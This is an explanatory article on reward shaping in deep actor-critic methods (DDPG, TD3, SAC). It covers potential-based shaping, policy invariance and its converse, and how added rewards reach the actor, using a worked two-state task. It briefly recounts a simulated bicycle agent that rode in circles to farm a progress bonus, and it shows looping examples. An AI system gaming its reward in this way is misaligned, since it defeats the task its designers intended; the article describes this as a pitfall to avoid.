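# Reward shaping in deep actor-critic methods (DDPG, TD3, SAC) and when it changes the optimal policy

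## What are reward shaping, an actor and a critic?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds an extra term to the reward during training, usually because the reward that defines the task comes too rarely to learn from. The extra term can speed up learning a great deal, but a badly chosen one can teach the agent to do something other than the task.

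Designers often use shaping in continuous control, where actions are real numbers such as the torques on a robot's joints. Three standard algorithms for these problems are DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, 2015), TD3 (twin delayed DDPG, 2018) and SAC (soft actor-critic, 2018). All three are deep actor-critic methods, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates how good each action is.

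### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to the next state s'. These four items make up a transition. The task reward, R, defines the task, and people use it to judge the trained agent.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The return is the sum

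r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy also picks the first action. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), which introduced DDPG, sets up the problem in these terms. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. More than one policy can be optimal, which is why the theory of shaping is stated in terms of a set of optimal policies.

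### A task with two states

A small example task has two states, A and B, and an exit, G. From A, the agent can only go to B, for a reward of 0. From B, it can return to A for a reward of 0 or exit at G for a reward of 10, which ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The discount factor is 0.9.

The optimal values follow from two equations. A leads only to B, so V(A) = 0.9 × V(B). At B the agent takes the better of its two options, so V(B) is the larger of 10 (exiting) and 0.9 × V(A) (going back to A). Going back to A and returning takes two steps, so it is worth 0.81 × V(B), which is always less than V(B). Exiting must therefore be the better option, so V(B) = 10 and V(A) = 9.

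| State | Action | Task reward | Next state | Optimal Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to B | 0 | B | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | return to A | 0 | A | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| B | exit at G | 10 | none | 10 |

The only optimal policy is to go to B and then exit. A detour through A reduces the return by 1.9, and an agent that never exits receives no reward.

These are the values under the best policy. A worse policy has different values, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent flips a fair coin at B, V(B) falls to about 8.4, and the Q-value of returning to A falls from 8.1 to about 6.8, because the agent may go back to A again when it next reaches B.

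### Sparse rewards and the added term

In the two-state task, an agent that acts at random finds the reward within a few steps. Larger tasks with a single reward at the end are far harder. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a task in which the state is a string of n bits and each action flips one bit. The agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings. Beyond that size, they argued, a standard algorithm will never receive any reward other than −1, so it can't tell good actions from bad ones. In their experiment, DQN, a method that learns Q-values for a fixed list of actions, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

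In robotics experiments, DDPG alone could not learn to push, slide or pick up an object with a simulated arm when the only signal was success or failure. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reported that SAC's early training was slow and noisy on two robot manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, since the agent gets no signal until it succeeds by chance. Wiewiora (2003) pointed out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent must reach the goal at least once before it can find an optimal policy, and that this search can take time exponential in the size of the task if its initial value estimates are too low.

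Reward shaping is meant to give the agent feedback when the task reward provides none. The designer adds a shaping term F to the task reward R and trains the agent on R + F, but still judges the result by R alone. For example, F might reward each step towards the goal, long before the agent reaches it. In the 2026 robot experiments, the best results came from adding a dense signal learned from demonstrations to the sparse task reward.

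*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that some authors call any change to the reward "shaping". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reserves the word for an added term and treats replacing the task reward as a separate technique. The narrower sense is the useful one here because the main theorem concerns added terms. The distinction also matters when interpreting older experiments. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several distance-based rewards on their robot tasks, and DDPG failed with all of them. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box because clumsy pushes brought penalties. Because these rewards replaced the success signal, the failures are a warning about dense rewards in general and weaker evidence about the sum R + F.

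Shaping terms fall into two kinds:

- **Potential-based shaping** uses F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is a function that gives each state a number and γ is the learner's own discount factor.
- **Ad hoc shaping** is any shaping term that its designer did not build to have this form, such as a progress bonus or an energy penalty.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based terms leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, under conditions that matter in practice. This property is called policy invariance. Ad hoc terms don't guarantee it. For example, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) doesn't claim invariance for its generated rewards, which can include milestone bonuses and penalties for stagnation. Bahrpeyma recounts the best-known failure, a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle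 received a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

### What the actor and the critic do

An agent with a short list of possible actions can choose the action with the highest Q-value. Continuous actions can't be listed this way, and dividing each one into steps does not help much. Lillicrap and colleagues calculated that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and fine control needs many more settings. Searching for the best action at every time step would be too slow.

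The actor removes the need for that search. It is a network that takes a state and outputs an action, and training adjusts it to increase the critic's estimate for that action. The critic is a network that estimates Q(s,a). Training moves each of its estimates towards a target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The reward enters only this target, so a shaping term can influence the actor only through the critic.

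In DDPG the critic estimates the value of actions under the current actor, which is usually some way from optimal. The critic therefore has to track values that change as the actor learns. For the coin-flipping agent, the correct estimate for returning to A rises from 6.8 to 8.1 as the actor learns to exit every time it reaches B, though the task stays the same.

The algorithm also uses a replay buffer and a target network to keep training stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws random batches for training. Consecutive transitions are very similar, and neural networks train poorly on such data, so mixing old and new experience helps. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic (DDPG keeps one of the actor too) that supplies the next-state estimate in the training target. Without it, every update to the critic would also change the critic's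 training target, and the estimates can diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks was very poor in many of their environments.

DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy, which means they can learn about one policy from transitions that another policy produced. A replay buffer requires this because it holds actions from older versions of the actor, with random noise added for exploration. On-policy methods need fresh data from the current policy and discard it after use. Storing transitions matters for shaping because each one normally includes the reward the agent received at the time, with the shaping term already added.

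TD3 is a modified DDPG with two critics instead of one. SAC also has two critics, but its actor samples each action from a probability distribution. The algorithm adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out that distribution is. A number called the temperature, α, sets the weight of the bonus relative to reward. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of particle physics applications, counts SAC among the most widely used algorithms for continuous control.

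### Two ways for an episode to end

An episode ends by termination or truncation. Termination happens when the task itself ends, for example because the agent reaches the goal or the robot falls over. No further reward follows, so the value after termination is 0. In truncation, a time limit cuts the episode off. The agent could have carried on, so the critic should still count the estimated value of the last state.

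*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for training environments, explains the difference with a car race. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

In the two-state task, suppose a time limit stops an episode just after the agent moves from A to B. The right target for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but a program that records the time-out as a termination will use 0. Episodes that do not time out at that point give a target of 9 for the same move, so the critic's estimate settles between 0 and 9. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a common mistake. Current software makes it easier to avoid. For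 example, *Jaxnasium* (2026) reports time-outs and terminations as separate flags.

### Three questions about a shaping term

"Does shaping change the optimal policy?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

1. Does the set of optimal policies change?
2. Does the algorithm still aim at that set?
3. Does the policy that the agent actually learns change?

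Whether shaping changes the set of optimal policies depends only on the task with reward R and the task with reward R + F, not on the learning algorithm.

The policy an algorithm is trained toward depends on its objective and its implementation. Even without shaping, this policy can differ from the optimal policy for R. For example, SAC maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so its ideal policy keeps some randomness. In the two-state task with α = 1, the optimal policy under SAC's objective exits from B about 85% of the time and otherwise goes back to A, although going back is never optimal for R. Recording time-outs as terminations also changes which policy the algorithm is trained toward, because the critic then learns the values of a slightly different task.

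The learned policy also depends on the initial estimates, the exploration, the network and the number of training steps. Suppose an agent in the two-state task starts with every Q-value at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties by returning to A. It receives 0 at every step, so its estimates never change and it moves between A and B forever. The optimal policy is still to exit, but the agent never learns it.

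A proof of policy invariance does not establish what an agent will learn. The proof compares policies by their returns, but at the start of training the agent has only early estimates of those returns and the rewards it receives. A shaping term deliberately changes those rewards from the first step. This can lead the agent to the goal sooner, or it can misdirect its exploration until the training budget runs out.

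In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a simple tabular learner on a 25 by 25 grid. They used the true optimal value of each cell as the potential, which should be about the best hint a function of the state can give. When every Q-value started at 0, the agent found a good route quickly. When the Q-values started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. The task, the potential and the optimal policies were the same in every run.

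The effect also occurs with deep networks. Müller and Kudenko tested DQN on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They shifted the potential by various constants, and only two settings reliably produced a policy that solved the task. DQN has no actor, so this is indirect evidence for DDPG, TD3 and SAC. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) is somewhat closer evidence because its experiments included continuous control. It found that adding the same constant to every reward changed how agents learned. In a task that never ends, such a constant shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

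## How does an added reward reach the actor in DDPG, TD3 and SAC?

A shaping term F reaches the actor only through the critic, so it can change the agent's behavior only in states where it raises the critic's estimate for some actions more than for others.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus F to the two-state task, with F = 1 whenever the agent moves from A to B and F = 0 otherwise. The bonus changes the comparison between actions at B, because returning to A now leads to another bonus. It can't change what the agent does at A, where the agent has no choice.

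### A training step in DDPG

DDPG draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and computes a target for each one:

y = R + F + γ(1 − d) Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

Here μ is the actor, and the primes on Q and μ mark the slowly changing target copies. The flag d is 1 if the transition ended in termination and 0 otherwise, so the target for exiting at G is R + F alone. Lillicrap and colleagues' pseudocode omits this flag, as do the original TD3 and SAC papers. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) describes SAC as storing the flag with every transition. The critic then takes a gradient step that reduces the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y.

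The actor's step uses only the states in the batch. For each state the program computes the action the actor would choose now, and then how the critic's estimate would change if that action moved slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for the actor's weights θ is the batch average of

∇ₐQ(s,a) × ∇_θ μ(s), evaluated at a = μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and the second is the effect of the actor's weights on the action. Andrychowicz and colleagues write the same update as a loss, −Q(s, μ(s)), averaged over states from the buffer, and neither R nor F appears in this loss.

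F need not be smooth, because the actor follows the critic's slope. A yes-or-no bonus has no useful slope, but the network that fits it does. However, training fits the critic's values and not its slopes, so a critic with small errors in value can still push the actor in a wrong direction. F is also recorded at the stored action, while the actor follows the critic's slope at the action it would choose now. These actions usually differ, so the critic has to generalise between them.

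F takes time to affect the values of other state-action pairs. Suppose the critic already has the correct values for the unshaped two-state task when the designer adds the bonus. The target for moving from A to B rises immediately from 9 to 0 + 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The target for returning from B to A stays at 8.1 because the target critic still has the old value of 9 for A. As the target critic updates, the target for returning rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that target networks may slow learning in this way.

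Once the values have converged, exiting is worth 10 and returning is worth 9. The gap has shrunk from 1.9 to 1, even though F is zero for both actions at B. The critic estimates the discounted sum of all future R + F, so a bonus at one state can change the agent's choice at an earlier state.

### TD3: two critics and a noisy target

An actor that climbs the critic's estimate tends to find actions that the critic rates too highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured this in DDPG on two simulated walking tasks and found clear overestimation in both. TD3 counters it with a second critic and a lower target:

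y = R + F + γ(1 − d) min(Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã))

ã = μ′(s′) + ε

The noise ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, clipped to ±0.5. Both critics train towards the same target y. The actor updates once for every two critic updates, and it follows the gradient of Q₁ alone.

F still enters at the same place, but these changes alter how its effects spread. The noise averages the next state's value over nearby actions. If a bonus rewards only a very narrow range of actions, the critic can learn its full size for those actions, but the value that reaches earlier states is averaged with that of nearby actions that don't earn the bonus. The delay gives the critic more time to learn the effects of F before the actor is updated.

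When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum of the two critics' estimates from TD3, the average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fell from about 4,185 to 850. On HalfCheetah, another running task, the return rose slightly.

Fujimoto and colleagues also showed that if each update leaves an error δ, the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus future errors. A noisy F therefore makes the critic's estimates noisier, which in turn makes the actor's gradient noisier.

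### SAC: probabilities instead of a single action

SAC also takes the minimum of two critics, but it draws the next action a′ from the current policy π and adds an entropy term:

y = R + F + γ(1 − d) [min(Q′₁(s′,a′), Q′₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

The term −α log π is larger when the policy was less likely to choose a′. This version comes from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). The earlier *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used a separate network for the value of a state and put the entropy term there, so F passed through one more network before reaching earlier states. The later paper dropped that network as unnecessary.

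The actor minimises the average of α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)). If the policy could take any shape, the solution would be

π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α)

In practice the actor outputs a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training brings it as close to this shape as it can.

The exponential makes SAC respond to changes in F that would not alter a deterministic actor's best action. In the two-state task with α = 1, SAC's ideal policy exits from B about 85% of the time. With the bonus of 1, returning to A is worth about 9.34 under SAC's objective, which includes future entropy, while exiting is still worth 10. The difference of 0.66 lowers the exit probability to about 66%. For DDPG and TD3, exiting is the best action at B with or without the bonus.

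### Only differences between actions count

If the added reward F raises Q by the same amount for every action in a state, the slope ∇ₐQ doesn't change, and neither do the actor's updates in DDPG and TD3. In SAC, this multiplies every exp(Q/α) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. For the same reason, a potential Φ(s) doesn't affect the actor's update once the critic is accurate.

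*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a diagnostic. It measures a reward component's influence by removing the component from the critic's total and checking how far the preferred action moves. In one example, a component adds a large amount to Q but almost the same amount for every action, so its influence is low. Another component has low influence because a stronger one outweighs it. The size of F in a training log is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the actor.

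PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy method popular in robotics, instead weights each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than the policy's average. It usually computes the advantage from rewards over many consecutive steps, so F from those steps enters the actor's update directly. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, argue that potential-based terms between the first and last step cancel in such sums. They chose SAC partly for that reason and used it for every agent they trained, so their experiments do not test the argument.

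### Where in the program to add F

The simplest place to add the extra reward F is a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the agent that replaces the original reward R with R + F before the transition goes into the replay buffer. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change. But the buffer then holds only the sum, unless the wrapper also records R, and stored values of F go out of date if F changes during training.

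The program can also store R and compute F each time it samples a batch. For a fixed F, this gives the same targets as a wrapper. The buffer must then contain everything F depends on. In an experiment on a real four-legged robot, Haarnoja and colleagues penalised large angular accelerations, which they calculated from the last three actions. An ordinary transition holds only one action, but theirs would have held enough to compute the penalty, because they had already included the past five observations and actions in the state.

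Recomputing the shaping term can also take a lot of compute. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trains a fast version of TD3 on batches of 32,768 transitions. If the shaping term is a neural network, recomputing it would take at least that many evaluations for every critic update.

With either method, the rest of the algorithm can stay as it is. Juliani and colleagues added a potential-based reward to SAC's critic target and changed nothing else. They tested this on 18 tasks after hiding some of the robot's sensor readings from the agent. The median score was 9% above unshaped SAC with potentials from their own method, and 15% below it with potentials from a standard offline learning method. They also multiplied F by a constant and found that values of 1 or less worked best.

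A designer can also leave the reward alone and add a fixed function b(s,a) to the output of the critic network N(s,a). If the program uses N + b wherever it would use Q, and trains on R alone, the network has to fit

R + [γ(1 − d) b(s′,a′) − b(s,a)] + γ(1 − d) N′(s′,a′)

The network trains as though the term in square brackets were an added reward, but the total N + b still trains towards the task's own values. Suppose the designer gives returning to A an offset of 5. Once the agent has learned to exit, the correct total for returning is still 8.1, so the network learns to output 3.1. The offset changes where learning starts, which is the idea behind Wiewiora's result on initial Q-values, but it can't permanently add an arbitrary F.

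Adding b only to the actor's objective trains the actor to maximize Q + b, which includes the immediate b but not any b it would collect later.

### A separate critic for F

A program can also train one critic on R and another on F, and add their estimates in the actor's loss. For a fixed policy π this is exact:

Q_{R+F}(s,a) = E[Σ γᵏ(R_k + F_k)] = E[Σ γᵏR_k] + E[Σ γᵏF_k] = Q_R(s,a) + Q_F(s,a)

Both sums run over the same states and actions, so the expectation splits in two.

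The equation fails if each critic estimates values for a different policy. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gives DDPG's critic one output per reward term for a walking robot, criticises an earlier design for this. In that design, each output was computed as if the agent would next take the best action for that output's reward alone. In the two-state task with a bonus of 1, the critic for F would value returning to A as if the agent circled forever, at 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. Adding the task value of 8.1 gives 12.8, which is more than the 10 for exiting. The agent would therefore keep circling and never collect the task reward, even though exiting is the best policy for R + F.

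Separate critics are attractive mainly because the designer can change the weight of F without changing either critic's target for a given policy. If the actor maximizes Q_R + wQ_F, the weight w appears only in the actor's loss. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same argument about SAC's entropy bonus in *Mind Your Entropy*. SAC usually adjusts the bonus's weight, α, during training, and each adjustment changes the critic's target. Zhan and colleagues instead trained one critic on reward and another on entropy, and applied α only in the actor's loss. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, their agent reached an average return of about 12,500, against 10,800 for the algorithm they built on. They also changed how the algorithm sets α, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate critics.

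The same issue arises when designers phase in a shaping term. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) increases the weights of its penalties as the robot stays upright for longer. A single critic trained on the summed reward has to relearn its values as those weights rise.

TD3 and SAC complicate the sum because they take a minimum. Suppose two networks each estimate Q_R and Q_F for the same action:

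| | Q_R | Q_F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Network 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Lower value in each column | 8 | 1 | 10 |

A single critic for R + F would use 10, the smaller of the two sums. Taking the minimums separately gives 8 + 1 = 9. The sum of the minimums never exceeds the minimum of the sums, so any error lowers the estimate. The error can also accumulate. In a task that never ends, a shortfall of 1 at every step would lower the estimates by 9 when γ = 0.9.

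MacGlashan and colleagues tested this problem in a version of SAC with a separate output for each reward component. When the agent took the minimum separately for each component, it did significantly worse than ordinary SAC across eight tasks. Their remedy takes all the component values from the network with the smaller total, here 9 and 1, which restores the correct sum. They also needed a method for handling conflicts between the components' gradients. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

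Averaging the two networks' outputs avoids the problem, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. In work on humanoid locomotion, Seo and colleagues found that averaging also improved performance when the networks used layer normalisation. The minimum generally worked better in their earlier FastTD3 networks, which did not use layer normalisation.

### How large should F be?

The effect of F depends on its discounted sum, which can be much larger than its value at any single step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at every step adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 if the agent can collect it indefinitely. If only some actions let the agent keep collecting the bonus, it can influence the choice of action as much as a task reward of 10.

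In SAC, the size of the whole reward also matters. In their first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues varied it on the Ant task. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and did not exploit the reward. With large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. *Dejavu* (2025), a robotics project that combined SAC with several similarity rewards, took account of this and reports weights that keep the total reward in a moderate range.

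In their second paper, Haarnoja and colleagues made α easier to choose by adjusting it automatically until the policy's average entropy matches a set level. This corrects for a change in the scale of the whole reward, but not for a change in the balance between R and F. If F gives some actions much higher values than others, the policy narrows and the algorithm raises α. The higher α also weakens the effect of R, even in states where F makes no difference.

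Reward normalisation can also shift the balance between reward and entropy in SAC. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the reward using a running record of the discounted return. If adding F doubles the spread of returns, the method divides R by about twice as much. This leaves the ranking of policies by R + F unchanged, but it makes SAC more random if α is fixed. The method does not subtract the average reward, because shifting every reward by a constant can change the optimal policy in episodic tasks.

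The order of operations also matters. If a program normalises R and then adds an unscaled F, R's share of the total reward falls as the agent improves, because larger task returns increase the divisor.

*Momba* (2026), a method for tasks with several objectives, normalises each reward component by the largest return observed for that component. This helps combine objectives by making the components similar in size, but it can undo a designer's choice of a small F. In the two-state task, an agent that always goes straight to the exit observes a maximum return of 10 from R and 1 from F. Scaling both to the same maximum is equivalent to raising the bonus from 1 to 10. Returning to A would then be worth 8.1 + 9 = 17.1, compared with 10 for exiting. Once the agent began to circle, the maximum for F would rise, so F's weight would fall.

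Large shaping terms cause a further problem for distributional critics, which estimate a probability for each return on a fixed list instead of a single average return. The designer sets the list's minimum and maximum in advance. If the maximum is 10 and F raises the true values of two actions to 12 and 14, the critic's estimate for each can be at most 10. When both estimates are 10, the actor's update does not favor the better action. A wider range avoids this but spaces the same number of entries further apart. With 101 entries, the spacing is 0.2 for a range from −10 to 10, and 2 for a range from −100 to 100.

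FastTD3 uses a critic of this type. Seo and colleagues found its limits fairly easy to tune and suggested reward normalisation as an alternative. Either way, the limits depend on the reward used in training, so a designer who adds F later has to check them again. The designer may also need to adjust the reward itself, since FastTD3 and PPO learned different gaits from the same reward.

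## Which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions, and therefore the set of optimal policies, stays the same in every environment. Other shaping terms can preserve the optimal policies in a particular environment, but none does so in every environment.

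### The theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that if F has this form, R and R + F have the same optimal policies, whether the potential is a good hint or a bad one.

The result requires F to use the same discount factor as the learner and the potential to be bounded, meaning its values stay within fixed limits. If the task can end, the potential must be 0 wherever it ends. The theorem also covers γ = 1 if every policy eventually reaches the end of the task.

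The course notes *Reward Shaping*, last updated in 2025, credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975, long before the theorem became known in reinforcement learning.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and then visits s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the shaping terms over these three steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

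The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Both copies carry the factor γ, so they cancel. The same happens to s₂ with the factor γ². Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task has ended by step n, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it goes on forever, which the theorem allows only for γ below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 because γⁿ does and Φ is bounded. With γ = 0.9 and potentials no larger than 100, this term is below 0.003 after 100 steps. In both cases, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

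Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force such as gravity. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends only on where the path starts and ends.

Because the sum is the same for every route from s₀, it is also the same on average when the policy or the environment is random. For every policy, optimal or not, the values under R + F are therefore

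Q_{R+F}(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) − Φ(s)

V_{R+F}(s) = V_R(s) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action or the policy. If one policy's expected return from a state is 3 higher than another's under R, it is also 3 higher under R + F. The same policies are therefore optimal under both rewards, which proves the theorem.

It also proves the stronger result that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, and that a near-optimal policy still falls short of the optimum by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that this may matter in practice, because reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find the best policy. An agent that stops at a suboptimal policy benefits from a reward that ranks suboptimal policies correctly.

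Ng and colleagues' theorem also has a proof that looks only one step ahead, which is closer to how a critic learns. The optimal Q-values for R satisfy

Q(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The second equation is the first with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. Such an equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function for R + F.

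### The two-state task with a potential

In the two-state task, let Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0 and Φ(B) = φ, where φ is any number. A positive φ rewards the agent for reaching B, which is next to the exit.

| Move | Shaping term F | Q without F | Q with F | Q with F if φ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9φ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B to A | −φ | 8.1 | 8.1 − φ | 3.1 |
| B to exit at G | −φ | 10 | 10 − φ | 5 |

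An agent that goes from A to B and back collects 0.9φ on the first step and −φ on the second, which is worth −0.9φ after discounting, so the loop earns 0.9φ − 0.9φ = 0. An agent that goes straight to the exit collects 0.9φ and then 10 − φ, so its return from A is 0.9φ + 0.9(10 − φ) = 9, as before. At B, exiting is still 1.9 better than returning to A, whatever the value of φ.

The earlier bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, by contrast, has no matching penalty when the agent leaves B, so the agent earns another 1 on each trip round the loop.

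Under potential-based shaping, looping can't raise the agent's return relative to other policies. Bahrpeyma states the theorem this way, which is more careful than the description sometimes given, that a loop always earns exactly 0. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, Φ(A) = −10 and the other potentials are 0. Moving from A to B earns a shaping term of 10, and moving back earns −9, so each loop from A earns 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. An agent that circles forever collects 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10 in total. But an agent that goes to B and exits also collects 10 in shaping terms, all on the first step, and then gets the task reward as well. A positive total around a loop is therefore not enough to show that a shaping term has changed the task.

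### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The theorem also has a converse. If a fixed shaping term F is not potential-based, then there is some environment and some task reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the converse in this form.

The proof constructs such an environment. Let G be a state that ends the task, and suppose first that F depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. Take Φ(s) = −F(s,G) for every other state, and Φ(G) = 0. If F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) held for every pair of states, F would be potential-based. Since F isn't, the equation must fail for some pair, and then

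Δ = F(s,s′) + γF(s′,G) − F(s,G)

is not zero. The first two terms are what the agent collects in shaping terms if it goes from s to G through s′, and the last is what it collects if it goes directly. The two routes pay different amounts.

We can now build an environment in which the agent at s must choose between these two routes, with task rewards that make the route with less shaping reward better under R by |Δ|/2. Adding F makes the other route better by |Δ|/2, which changes the optimal policy. If F also depends on the action, the same construction works with two actions that lead to the same next state but earn different shaping terms.

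For example, the bonus of 1 for moving from A to B adds 1 on the route from A through B to G and nothing on a direct route from A to G, so Δ = 1. The original task has no direct route, but suppose a designer adds a second door that lets the agent exit straight from A for a reward of 9.5. Going through B is worth 9 under R, so the agent should use the new door. With the bonus, going through B is worth 10, so it becomes optimal.

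The same bonus did no harm in the original task because exiting from B was worth 10 and returning to A was worth 9. The converse is compatible with both facts. It means that a term without the potential-based form is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment, but the term may still preserve it in the one environment the designer cares about. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes misread the converse as requiring all useful shaping to be potential-based.

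Designers usually know that some transitions are impossible. A robot arm, for example, can't jump from one side of the table to the other. Ng and colleagues' converse allows for transitions between any two states, so it leaves open whether such knowledge makes more shaping terms safe. Jenner and colleagues proved that it often doesn't. They assume that the designer knows only which transitions are impossible. They also require that if a state can lead to two different next states, a different action could lead to each, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. Under these conditions, bounded potential-based terms are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies for every environment the designer hasn't ruled out and every task reward.

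The two-state task meets these conditions because returning and exiting are separate actions. Someone who knows the layout perfectly but not the task reward can't be sure that the bonus of 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the reward for exiting is 4 instead of 10, circling forever with the bonus is still worth about 4.7, so the optimal policy is never to exit, even though exiting would be optimal without the bonus.

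### A larger class when the environment is fixed

If the environment and the task reward are both fixed, many more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Write R̃ for the new reward. It has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number, such that

E[R̃(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

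for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R.

Ψ(s) is the optimal value of s under the new reward. In effect, a designer can choose any value for each state and then set the rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve that value and all others fall short by any amount. Potential-based shaping is the stricter case in which every action falls short by the same amount as under the original reward.

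For the two-state task, the condition reduces to a single inequality. Let x be the new total reward for going from A to B, y the reward for returning to A and z the reward for exiting. Going to B and exiting must achieve the values exactly, so Ψ(B) = z and Ψ(A) = x + 0.9z. Returning must fall short, so y + 0.9Ψ(A) must be less than z, which simplifies to

0.9x + y < 0.19z

| Reward | 0.9x + y | 0.19z | Same optimal policy? |
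|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 1.9 | yes |
| With the bonus of 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | yes |
| With the bonus of 1, if exiting pays 4 | 0.9 | 0.76 | no |
| With the potential Φ(B) = φ | −0.19φ | 1.9 − 0.19φ | yes, for every φ |

The potential shifts both sides of the inequality equally, so the margin never changes. The bonus uses up almost half of it.

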